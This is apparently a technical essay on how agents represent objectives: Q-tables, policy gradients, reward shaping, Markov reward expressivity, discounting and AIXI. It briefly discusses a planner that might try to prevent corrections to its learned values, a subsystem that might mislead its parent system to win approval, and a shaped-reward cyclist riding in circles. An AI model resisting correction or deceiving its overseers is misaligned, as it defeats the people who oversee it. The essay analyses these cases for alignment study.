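Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.5, B's entry starts at 0, and the entry for payday is already 12. B's entry then rises to 5.4, 8.1 and 9.45, approaching 10.8. When outcomes are random, many small adjustments average over them, so the agent never has to store a probability. It can discard each reward after using it once.

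After training, the table holds 10 for A and 10.8 for B, and the program picks the larger number. The table doesn't store the rewards or γ separately. The same two entries would result if A gave a reward of 0.5 per step, B gave about 11.37 and γ were 0.95. An engineer who found the entry of 12 for payday elsewhere in the table, and who knew that B gives no reward before then, could divide 10.8 by 12 to recover γ = 0.9. The agent has no procedure for doing this, so it can't adjust to a change in γ without learning again.

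Even learning again with γ set to 0.95 in the learning rule may fail. If the agent faces the same choice in run after run and always picks the larger entry, it will only ever take B, so B's entry will rise to 11.4 while A's stays at 10. To learn that A is worth 20, it has to sometimes choose A at random and stay in that job long enough. A planner that stores the pay schedules and γ separately can work this out in a single calculation.

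### Training a policy, and searching with a network

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. For example, an agent might have a single adjustable number, θ, and take job B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At γ = 0.9 its expected discounted total is 10(1 − p) + 10.8p, or 10 + 0.8p. The slope of this total with respect to θ is 0.8p(1 − p), which is 0.2 when θ is 0 and p is one half. Because the slope is positive, training increases θ, and when θ reaches about 4.6 the agent takes B 99% of the time. Real training software has to estimate the slope from sample runs. In the simplest version, it makes each action the agent took more probable in proportion to the discounted total that followed.

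The trained agent consists of θ and a rule for turning it into a probability. It has no values for the two jobs and doesn't compare them when it acts. If γ were 0.95, the expected total would be 20 − 8.6p and the slope would be negative, but only further training could use that slope. Many systems train a value function alongside the policy to steady the estimates, but the finished policy can run without it.

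Tree search with a learned value network combines looking ahead with stored values. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Its successor, MuZero, also learned to predict the rewards along the way. In these systems, the search applies the objective to the first few steps, and the network estimates the value of everything after them.

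Changing γ in the search therefore changes only part of the value calculation. Suppose a network has learned at γ = 0.9 that working in job A is worth 10, and an engineer sets γ to 0.95 in the search. A search of n steps gives job A a value of 20 − 10 × 0.95^n, while job B's value is 11.4. With a two-step search, A's value is 10.98 and the agent takes B. With a three-step search, A's value is 11.43 and the agent correctly takes A. That value is still far from the true value of 20 because the network's estimate uses the old discount factor.

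An agent can also behave usefully without maximising anything. A commenter on the essay *On Goal-Models* describes decision transformers, networks that learn to predict what happens in recordings of agents at work. Someone specifies a desired outcome, such as winning an Atari game, and the system takes the action it predicts would have come before that outcome. The commenter points out that the system doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to produce the outcome. For instance, suppose 90 people in the recordings took job A, 10 took job B, and all of them ended up satisfied. A network given the outcome "satisfied" would take job A about nine times in ten, regardless of how good each job was. In practice, the specified outcome is often a total score, so someone has to label the recordings by adding up the rewards in each.

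In the table, "training" means that the training procedure dealt with the part and left only its results in the agent.

| Design | Utility | Discounting | Summing | Expectation | Maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive look-ahead | Data | Data | Instructions | Instructions, with probabilities as data | Instructions |
| AIXI | Data, as rewards from outside and predictions of them | Instructions | Instructions | Instructions, with weights as data | Instructions |
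| Value iteration, with the model kept | Data | Data | Instructions | Instructions, with probabilities as data | Instructions |
| Q-table after training | Training | Training | Training | Training | Instructions for the present choice, training for later ones |
| Policy network after policy-gradient training | Training | Training | Training | Training | Training |
| Tree search with a learned value network | Data for the steps searched, training beyond | Data or instructions for the steps searched, training beyond | Instructions for the steps searched, training beyond | Instructions for the steps searched, training beyond | Instructions for the steps searched, training beyond |
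| Network that predicts actions from a desired outcome | Labels on the recordings | Usually nowhere | Labels, if they are total scores | Nowhere | Nowhere |

Whether part of the objective counts as data or instructions depends partly on the programmer, who could write a look-ahead agent's discount factor, γ = 0.9, into its code or have the agent read it from a file. But summing, averaging and maximising are operations, and none of these designs stores them as statements that the agent can consult.

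### The tortoise's regress

An engineer might try to make the objective fully explicit by storing the sentence "maximise expected discounted utility" in the agent's memory. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the story of the stubborn tortoise, shows step by step why that can't be enough. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
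- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third length.

The Tortoise refuses to accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C once Achilles has written it in his notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs another premise, (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

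The same thing can happen with an objective. Suppose an agent's memory contains two sentences:

1. Take the action with the highest expected discounted utility.
2. Taking job B has the highest expected discounted utility.

The agent will not take job B if nothing in it acts on these sentences. An engineer could add a third sentence, "If 1 and 2 hold, take job B", but this would not help if nothing acted on that sentence either. The same is true of a fourth sentence about how to use the other three. Some process in the agent has to turn sentences into action without needing another sentence that says to do so.

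Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Created Already In Motion* (2008) applies the story to action using an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind might believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. These beliefs won't lead it to save the toddler unless it also has a process that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the system that controls its actions. Proving that minds with such a process are more fuzzle than minds without it wouldn't help either, because the proof could change only a mind that already had a process for replacing its own code with code it believed to be more fuzzle.

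An agent's processor carries out an instruction because of how its circuits work, without first needing a premise about circuits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* notes that every computer has some hard-wired rules of this kind. One commenter objected that the process would need a second process to tell it to run, and so on for ever. That would be true if the process were another sentence rather than something the circuits carry out. Cummins goes further and argues that a system has representations only because of the instructions it executes. For example, the 0.9 in a planner's memory is a discount factor only because some procedure multiplies future rewards by it.

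The regress therefore rules out only an objective that is stated but not executed. An agent could still both state and execute its objective, even if its hard-wired part doesn't refer to utility. That part could be a general interpreter that carries out whatever instruction is stored in a certain place in memory. If the instruction is to take the action with the highest expected discounted utility, the agent will take job B at γ = 0.9. If "highest" is changed to "lowest", it will take job A. In this design, all five parts of the objective are in memory, and the interpreter is equally suited to any other goal.

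This interpreter alone wouldn't give the agent a stated objective, for the reason Cummins gave about the chess program on a disk. The agent must also be able to use the instruction in its own reasoning, for example to predict what a copy with a different γ would do. The regress doesn't prevent this, because a program can use the same text as both an instruction and a premise. The Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself when it can prove that this would be an improvement, relies on being able to reason about its own goal and code.

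Philosophers disagree about what Carroll's story shows. Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, counts at least four kinds of moral drawn from it. Peter Railton and James Dreier connected it with the rationality of taking the means to one's ends. Brunero (2005) argues against their accounts and says the threat of a regress shows only that this kind of rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. For a machine, the engineering conclusion holds on any of these views. The machine's program has to do the combining, because storing such a commitment as one more sentence would start the regress again.

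Having a suitable process doesn't guarantee that an agent will run it at the right time. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay mentions that people can know the word "aqueduct", and know that "aqua" is Latin for water, without noticing the connection. An agent could similarly store its objective and all the relevant facts, have a good procedure for combining them, and still take the wrong job because it never ran the procedure.

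### When learned values depart from the reward

In several of the designs, the agent consults a learned value function, which can differ from the reward that trained it. Suppose job B's employer stops paying, and a Q-learning agent with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5 faces the choice repeatedly. On the first run it takes B, and when no money arrives, its learned value for payday falls from 12 to 6. But its value for choosing B is still 10.8, so it takes B again. That value falls to 8.1 on the second run, and the agent takes A on the third, after taking an unpaid job twice. Either its goal was pay and it was mistaken about where to find it, or its goal was job B until training changed that goal.

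The case for locating the goal in the reward is that the value function is, by definition, a prediction of future reward, and the learning rule treats any difference between the two as an error to correct. Hibbard similarly places the goal of reinforcement learning outside the agent, because the environment defines the rewards, which are part of the problem the agent has to solve. In his own approach to ethical AI, by contrast, the utility function is part of the agent's definition. Wyeth and Hutter also describe standard AIXI as maximising an external reward signal. This fits AIXI well, because AIXI predicts rewards directly and chooses actions by their predicted total reward, without a separately learned value function.

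*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues the opposite for agents that plan with learned models. Such an agent can't apply the true reward function to an imagined situation, so it evaluates plans using values learned from past rewards and aims at what those values favour. The essay describes the system as an agent with desires and a small demon that edits them whenever the reward is unexpected. Together they tend to maximise reward, although the agent by itself pursues its desires.

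On this picture, the agent may not come to desire reward itself. The demon understands nothing about the world, so it may simply raise the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about when an unexpected reward arrived. Suppose a child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict them just as well. By then candy already predicts the rewards, so they are no surprise and the demon doesn't edit the person's desires. The person still wants candy, and learning about the brain signals isn't enough to make the person want them.

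MuZero predicts both rewards and values, so a planner can partly check its predictions by comparing them. If its reward model predicts 12 on payday but its value function assigns that day a value of 5, with no negative rewards expected afterwards, the two are inconsistent and the planner can adjust one to fit the other. But it might adjust the wrong one, because only rewards received from the environment can show which prediction is right, or whether both are wrong.

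For a Q-table, the disagreement is mostly about the word "goal". The table is the best guide to the agent's next choice, but the reward is usually a better guide to its choices after much more training in the same environment. If training has stopped, changing the rewards will not alter the agent's choices, so calling reward its present goal explains little.

The difference is greater for a planner that understands how it learns. If it wanted reward, it would have reason to welcome corrections to its value function, since better predictions would help it get more reward. If it wanted the things its value function favours, it might try to prevent the corrections. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares this to human attitudes. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream may not mind coming to prefer strawberry, but most parents would be horrified at gradually ceasing to love their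 children.

Such a planner could also learn to want reward itself, because its model of the world can include its own reward signal. The essay distinguishes a weak form of this desire, in which the agent wants more reward if all else is equal, from a strong form, in which it cares about nothing else. In the weak form, reward competes with candy and everything else the agent values. Reward would be the agent's top-level objective only in the strong form. Even then, the agent would need the right discount factor and the right way of adding up rewards to have the objective that its designers wrote into the training.

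## How a top-level objective differs from a subgoal when both are written down

Engineers routinely store subgoals, such as having a charged battery, in a robot's memory in a form its planning program can read. They could store the discounted objective there too, but it would be a very different kind of statement, and the methods planners use on stored subgoals don't work on it.

### A charged battery and a discounted sum

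A classical planner is a program that receives a description of the present state, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. The goal is a logical condition, such as

charged(battery)

The planner compares this condition with the effects of each action. Suppose the action PLUG IN makes charged(battery) true, but the robot can do it only at the charger. Then at(robot, charger) becomes the next subgoal, and the planner looks for an action that achieves it. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, explain that a written goal helps a planner work out which facts are relevant and how far ahead to plan. Of the 67 papers on planning algorithms they looked at from three conferences in the 1990s, 55 defined success simply as making such a condition true.

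The discounted objective looks like this:

choose the policy π that maximises E[Σ γ^t r_t]

No action has "the total is at its maximum" among its effects, so the planner can't choose an action by matching its effects to the objective. The expression doesn't mention the battery either. The robot has to use its model of the world to find out whether charging is worthwhile, which it can't work out from the subgoal charged(battery) alone. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends delivering parcels, and has enough power for three more steps, after which it will be stuck for ever. For simplicity, suppose also that one charge lasts for ever. At γ = 0.9, delivering until the power runs out is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If charging takes k steps, charging first is worth 10 × 0.9^k. That is 5.90 when k is 5, but less than 2.71 when k is 13 or more, so the robot should then ignore the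 charger. At γ = 0.95, charging is worthwhile if it takes up to 37 steps.

A subgoal is either achieved or not, whereas a top-level objective can be met to different degrees. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) illustrates this with the difference between having enough paper clips and maximising paper clips. An agent with the first goal can finish once it has enough. A sensor can confirm that a battery is charged, but no sensor could confirm that a robot has maximised its expected discounted utility, because that would require comparing its policy with every other policy it could have followed.

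However, a comparison between policies is either true or false. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total, and a logician could write that as a condition on policies instead of on states of the world. So the objective can be stated in logic, but using the statement is difficult.

The condition charged(battery) describes one object at one moment, and a passing technician could make it true. The objective covers a probability distribution over futures that never end. The robot has to supply the probabilities from its own beliefs, and the value of its current action depends on what it will do later. If it will sit idle after charging, then charging is worth 0 instead of 5.90. For this kind of reason, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) argues that an agent's preferences should apply to a state together with the policy the agent will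 follow from there. A record of one journey isn't enough, because if the agent risked entering dangerous ground but happened to miss it, the record doesn't show how the agent would have behaved there.

Some subgoals, such as at(robot, charger), do mention the agent. But this subgoal represents the robot like any other object with a location, and doesn't describe its beliefs or later decisions.

### Turning conditions into preferences

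Haddawy and Hanks proved that choosing the plan most likely to achieve a goal maximises expected utility only if utility takes just two values, a high one for every future in which the goal holds at the end and a low one for all the others. The delivery robot's utility takes more than two values because later rewards are discounted more. Suppose one plan charges the battery with probability 0.95 but takes 12 steps, another charges it with probability 0.9 in 5 steps, and the robot gets nothing if charging fails. A planner that considers only the probability of charging will choose the first plan, but the second has the higher expected discounted reward, 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31 compared with 0.95 × 2.82 = 2.68.

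Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, give goals a looser meaning, in which a condition is a goal if the agent prefers it other things being equal. More exactly, they describe each outcome by whether the condition holds and by the values of some other attributes. The condition is a goal if, for any fixed values of the other attributes, the agent likes the outcome at least as much when the condition holds as when it doesn't. This allows some outcomes that meet the goal to be worse than some that don't. They use a stock example from planning research, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey might get poor bananas after a long delay and slip on a peel on the way, so some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without.

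By this definition, a charged battery is a goal for the robot even when the robot shouldn't charge, because the robot is better off with more power if the time, its location and its completed deliveries stay the same. But going to the charger changes the time and the location. Wellman and Doyle point out that, because of side effects like these, achieving a goal needn't raise expected utility.

What counts as a goal also depends on how we divide outcomes into attributes. Suppose someone prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and to go without one in dry weather. If the attributes are "raincoat" and "rain", wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, because the preference reverses when the rain stops. But if we replace "rain" with two other attributes, "raincoat in dry weather" and "no raincoat in dry weather", putting on a raincoat in dry weather changes these attributes too. We can then compare wearing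 a raincoat with not wearing one, with everything else held fixed, only in the rain. This makes wearing a raincoat a goal, although the person's preferences haven't changed. Wellman and Doyle suggest avoiding such problems by stating a more basic goal, such as staying dry.

Splitting a goal into parts can fail in a similar way. A person might prefer wearing two shoes to wearing none, but prefer none to one. Wearing the left shoe is then not a goal in its own right, because it makes things worse when the right foot is bare. Wellman and Doyle show that when planners split compound goals, the parts aren't guaranteed to be real goals. Their definition also doesn't determine which goal to choose when two conflict, such as when the robot can either charge its battery or deliver a parcel.

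Haddawy and Hanks settle such conflicts with numbers. The simplest version of their utility function is

U = k_1 U_1 + … + k_n U_n + k_R U_R

where each U_i measures how fully the agent has met goal i, U_R covers resources such as fuel, and the k's are weights. This works only if the worth of meeting one goal doesn't depend on how far the agent meets the others. A truck that has to be fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m. therefore has one goal with two components, since a full tank is little use to an empty truck.

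Haddawy and Hanks also model deadlines. In one example, an agent can deliver up to 10 tons of tomatoes an hour to a warehouse from 8 a.m. Each hourly delivery has a weight of 1/10 until noon, then 12/156 at 1 p.m., falling steadily to 1/156 at midnight. If utility is proportional to tonnage, a full load is worth 0.1 at 8 a.m. and about 0.077 at 1 p.m. These weights play the role of γ^t in the discounted sum, but they depend on the time of day and drop to zero after midnight, when the planner can stop. Their model requires such a cut-off, and they admit that it excludes goals whose value fades gradually for ever, as the value of discounted reward does.

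### Goals about the whole course of events

Linear temporal logic is a notation for conditions on entire histories. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A designer could use it to require that the robot stay off the stairs until its battery is charged, or that the battery always eventually be charged, meaning that every moment is followed by a later one at which it is charged.

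Like the discounted objective, the second requirement has no point of completion. But it is either true or false of a history, regardless of delay, so both a robot that charges every day and one that charges once a century satisfy it. No finite record could prove that a robot had satisfied the requirement or failed it.

A reward machine tracks which stage of a task an agent has reached. For a robot that collects and delivers parcels, the machine needs two states, "empty" and "carrying". When the robot reaches the depot, the machine switches from "empty" to "carrying" and gives no reward. When the robot then reaches the customer, the machine switches back and gives a reward of 1. If the reward depended only on the robot's location, the robot would also earn the reward for visiting the customer with no parcel. Abel and Ho mention reward machines as a common way to represent goals written in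 temporal logic.

An agent could keep a reward machine in memory and reason about it, for instance to work out that a second visit to the depot earns no reward while the agent is carrying a parcel. But the machine covers only utility, the first of the objective's five parts.

### Where a subgoal gets its worth

The delivery robot's only reason to charge its battery is to make deliveries. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a design in which every subgoal depends in this way on a top-level goal, called a supergoal. In this design, an event is desirable to the extent that the agent expects it to lead to a supergoal.

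In his example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, a difference of 14.81. If event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If one of A's consequences then becomes less attractive and A's desirability drops to 19, the difference falls to 10.06 and E's desirability to 8.35. Nobody has to edit this value, because it is derived entirely from the agent's other beliefs.

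Yudkowsky calls a system "cleanly causal" if we can view it as containing only supergoals, beliefs and decisions. In such a system, having the subgoal of charging the battery is the same as believing that a charged battery leads to a supergoal. He describes subgoals as stored intermediate results, which an agent with enough computing power could do without. A Q-table also stores such results, but without the beliefs behind them.

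The first step in a chain isn't always desirable, even if each step normally leads to the next and the last is desirable. Going to the charger in the back room normally leads to a charged battery, and a charged battery normally leads to deliveries. But if the back-room door locks behind the robot, going there never leads to deliveries. A clean system would assign no value to going to that charger, whereas an agent that copied desirability from each link to the next would go in and get stuck.

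Yudkowsky warns programmers against turning a subgoal into a supergoal. He says that if they want an AI to spend most of its time improving itself, they should ask why they want this and give the AI that reason, rather than make self-improvement valuable in its own right. A robot that valued charging for its own sake would keep returning to the charger even after its last customer had cancelled.

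Some travellers always leave for the airport 30 minutes early, even on days when they can see no need. Such a rule can look like a goal in its own right, but Yudkowsky argues that it is still a subgoal, because travellers can't foresee every delay and missing a flight is far worse than losing half an hour. He adds that people may not represent such rules as subgoals. A rule's value can therefore come from a higher goal even if the agent following it doesn't represent that connection.

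A subgoal is harder to keep tied to the top-level objective when a separate part of the agent pursues it. Suppose an agent that builds houses sets up a subsystem to design the stairs, which matter only as part of the house. If the subsystem had the whole objective, it would be a second house-builder, and dividing the work would save no work. If its only aim is good stairs, it will keep designing them after the client has switched to a bungalow that doesn't need them. If its aim is to get the main system's approval, it may find misleading the main system easier than improving the stairs.

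Designers may be able to build in the right links between subgoals and the top-level goal when they write each subsystem themselves. This is much harder when the agent finds its subsystems by trial and error, because a search for good stair designers could turn up one that designs good stairs while pursuing some other goal. This problem doesn't arise in Yudkowsky's clean system, because the mind that plans the stairs also holds the belief that links them to the house.

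### Adding subgoals to the reward

Designers often give an agent extra rewards for subgoals, a practice called reward shaping, because learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. These extra rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. A simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards its destination learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

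F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole history, the discounted sum of these rewards is

γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0) + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

Each Φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so if the potentials are bounded, the sum reduces to −Φ(s_0). The agent can't affect its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

Abel and Ho apply this to their marathon runner, who tries to beat the previous day's time. They point out that the runner must also take backsliding into account, or the best plan will be to slow down and speed up again forever. Suppose the runner has two speeds, starts slow, and discounts by γ = 0.9 per day. The potential is 0 for slow and 1 for fast. The table shows the total extra reward under three schemes.

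| Extra reward | Speed up and stay fast | Alternate | Stay slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for speeding up | 1 | 5.26 | 0 |
| 1 for speeding up, −1 for slowing down | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Potential-based: 0.9 for speeding up, −1 for slowing down, −0.1 for each day of staying fast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second scheme stops the runner from alternating, but it still adds 1 to the value of speeding up, which might outweigh a risk of injury. Under the third, the penalty for slowing down is slightly larger than the reward for speeding up, and there is a small penalty for staying fast. Only then does the original goal alone determine the decision.

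Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, changing the rewards may make a worse policy look best if the change does anything other than add a difference of potentials or multiply all rewards by a positive number. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that weren't differences of potentials, and gave ways to build potentials from subgoals. A designer can therefore safely write subgoals into the reward, but only by ensuring that they affect how fast the agent learns and not what it finally chooses to do.

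### Preferences that no Markov reward captures

Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that a designer can express any goal as a reward to maximise, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Most of them use Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by imagining a designer, Alice, who has to find a reward function that gets a learner, Bob, to do a task she has in mind. Alice can specify the task by listing the acceptable policies. A reward function captures the list if every policy on it has a higher discounted total reward than every policy off it.

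"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that no Markov reward function can capture some lists of acceptable policies. Its smallest interesting case has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. For example, a cleaning robot might move back and forth between a kitchen and a bathroom, with a red and a blue cloth to choose from in each. For hygiene, it should never use the same colour in both, so it may use red in the kitchen and blue in the bathroom, or the reverse.

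Let K_red be the reward for using red in the kitchen, and so on. If the robot starts in the kitchen, the value of each policy is proportional to one of these sums:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Red in kitchen, blue in bathroom | Yes | K_red + γB_blue |
| Blue in kitchen, red in bathroom | Yes | K_blue + γB_red |
| Red in both | No | K_red + γB_red |
| Blue in both | No | K_blue + γB_blue |

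The values of the two acceptable policies add up to K_red + K_blue + γ(B_red + B_blue), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards or γ can give both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones, even though the rule can be stated in one short sentence.

The obstacle is the robot's lack of memory. If the state included the colour of the last cloth, Alice could give a reward of 1 for changing colour, much as a reward machine would. Another solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a follow-up paper, proves that this can capture any set of deterministic policies. For the cleaner, one reward could count uses of red and another uses of blue, with a minimum for each. But the robot would then be meeting two requirements instead of maximising one sum.

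Abel and colleagues also sampled random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some lists could not be captured by any reward function. Such lists were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers found an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward function whenever one exists and reports when none does. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be in before she can write down his goal.

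Abel and Ho's informal summary overstates the theorem. They say that every finite environment has some list that no Markov reward captures, but the original theorem is only that some environments have such lists. The stronger claim fails in an environment with a single state, where Alice can capture any list by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

### The fifth axiom

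Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining a goal as a set of policies, because once someone has specified which policies are acceptable, the agent has little left to work out. They start instead from preferences over histories, or over lotteries between histories, and ask which preferences a Markov reward can represent.

If the preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, they have a utility function u. The reward for a step could then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. That reward generally depends on everything that has happened, so the agent might need a perfect memory to calculate it. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be one step of experience, A and B two possible continuations, and t·A the step t followed by A. In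 terms of utilities, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

So putting the same step before two continuations multiplies their difference in value by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, using two lotteries. The first gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B. The second gives t·B with the same probability and otherwise A. The agent must be indifferent between them. For example, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9. Then t·A is worth 1 + 9 = 10 and t·B is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. The first lottery is worth (10 + 0.9 × 4)/1.9 and the second is worth (4.6 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9, both about 7.16.

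Their theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r and discounts γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The usual objective is the special case in which γ(t) is the same for every step.

The cleaning robot breaks the fifth axiom. Under that axiom, the first step multiplies the difference in value between two continuations by a number that is never negative, so it can't reverse which one is better. But for the robot, blue in the bathroom is better after red in the kitchen, and red in the bathroom is better after blue in the kitchen.

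*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the older axioms also exclude goals that an agent can't compare and goals that are sensitive to risk. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint can break the axioms too. Suppose a robot wants to make as many deliveries as possible while using at most 5 units of energy on average. Plan A makes one delivery with 5 units, and plan B makes three with 6, so the robot must choose A. Now suppose that, whichever plan it chooses, there is a 50% chance that it will stay at home and use no energy. Plan B's average falls to 3 units, which is within the limit, so the robot should switch to B. The independence axiom forbids this switch, since the chance of staying at home is the same for both plans.

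Some risk-averse preferences over lotteries can't be represented by any reward function, however much memory is added to the state. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it will choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and say that adding the first payment to the state solves it. This lets a reward function make the agent's favourite policy optimal, but the underlying preference also violates independence. Suppose the agent subtracts three times the variance from the average. It prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. If we mix each with an equal chance of 0, the first becomes worth 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 and the second stays at 0, so the preference reverses.

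### Why one discount factor may not be enough

Even preferences that satisfy Bowling and colleagues' axioms may not fit a single γ. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks for ever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. Routes that change paths have their own utilities.

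A discounted sum can contradict the agent's preferences between those routes. In one example, jumping down from the middle path is worth 80 if done at once and 70 if done after one more step. At γ = 0.9 the extra step must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so repeating it for ever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. From the high path, the best route is worth 70, and starting it one step later is worth 60. That extra step must have a reward of −3, so repeating it for ever is worth −30. Pitis reports the same two totals. The discounted sum therefore ranks the high path below the middle one, although the agent prefers the high path by 50. With these values, the high path's total is 10 lower whatever γ is.

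The difficulty disappears if each path has its own discount. If each step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, staying there is worth 0, and delaying the jump is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70. If each step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, staying there is worth 50, and delaying the best route is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60.

Pitis derives discounts of this kind from seven axioms and lets some of them exceed 1, provided that the agent discounts in the long run. Earlier theorists had ruled this out, because utility could grow without limit if an agent repeated a step with a discount above 1 for ever. Pitis replies that some steps can't be repeated for ever, just as a chess player can't make the same pawn move on every turn. Bowling and colleagues keep their discounts between 0 and 1.

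The better the agent is at finding the best policy, the less this matters. Pitis also proves that, for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function gives the right value to the best policy. On the cliff, an agent that always finds the best policy will jump down to the low path whichever formula it uses. An agent that overlooks jumping and compares only staying on the high path with staying on the middle one will choose wrongly with a fixed γ. A written objective can therefore value the best policy correctly but misvalue the others, and an agent that misses the best policy has to choose among those others.

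### Choosing a language for goals

Abel and Ho organise these results by separating a goal's syntax (its written form and the rules for combining it with others) from its semantics (the ranking of policies it stands for). They think goals are useful partly because agents can combine them. Suppose a rat knows a good route to a big cheese via a small blue one, and another via a small pink one. If it averages the routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals and then plans a route, it can collect all three, but an agent that stores only policies doesn't have the goals to combine.

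They compare eleven goal languages by what each makes easy and what it can express. In the table below, "dynamic programming" means methods like value iteration.

| Goal language | Methods it supports | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Dynamic programming | The baseline |
| First-order logic, as in classical planning | Dynamic programming, logical combination | Same as baseline |
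| Temporal logic | Dynamic programming, logical combination | Greater, including goals about time |
| Average reward | Dynamic programming | Greater |
| Lexicographic goals, which put one aim strictly before another | No dynamic programming | Greater |
| Satisficing | Unknown | Greater |
| Programs that produce rewards | Varies | Greater, including goals about time |

"Greater" is a rough label, because average reward and discounted reward can each express preferences that the other can't. Average reward can express complete indifference to delay, which discounted reward can't do with any γ below 1. But average reward gives no weight to a single payment, so, unlike discounted reward, it can't express a preference for receiving 12 once over receiving nothing.

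Two goals can also differ in form but mean nearly the same thing. Abel and Ho's example is eating out less and cooking at home more. The second is easier to plan for, since it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Similarly, adding a potential-based reward changes the written form of an agent's goal but not the best policy. An agent that could read its own objective might therefore rewrite it in a more convenient form. It would first have to show that the new version leads to the same choices, which would require reasoning about what its objective means as well as pursuing it.

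## What limited computing power and changing concepts do to a written objective

An engineer can write "maximise expected discounted utility" in one line, but working out which action does this may take more computing power than any machine has. In some cases, no program could work it out. The terms of a written objective can also stop making sense when the agent replaces its model of the world.

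### Values that no program can compute

AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, has a short definition. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute its choices.

Suppose that some program could predict AIXI's every action. An environment could then run a copy of the program to predict AIXI's next action. It would give a reward of 0 for as long as AIXI does what the copy predicts, and a reward of 1 at every step once AIXI has done anything else. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would have given it some positive weight w from the start. As the zeros come in, AIXI would come to expect more of them if it keeps following the predictions. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value it expects from following them would eventually fall below w. But deviating would be worth at least w, because it earns the maximum in an environment with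 at least that much weight. AIXI would therefore deviate, and the program would have predicted its action wrongly.

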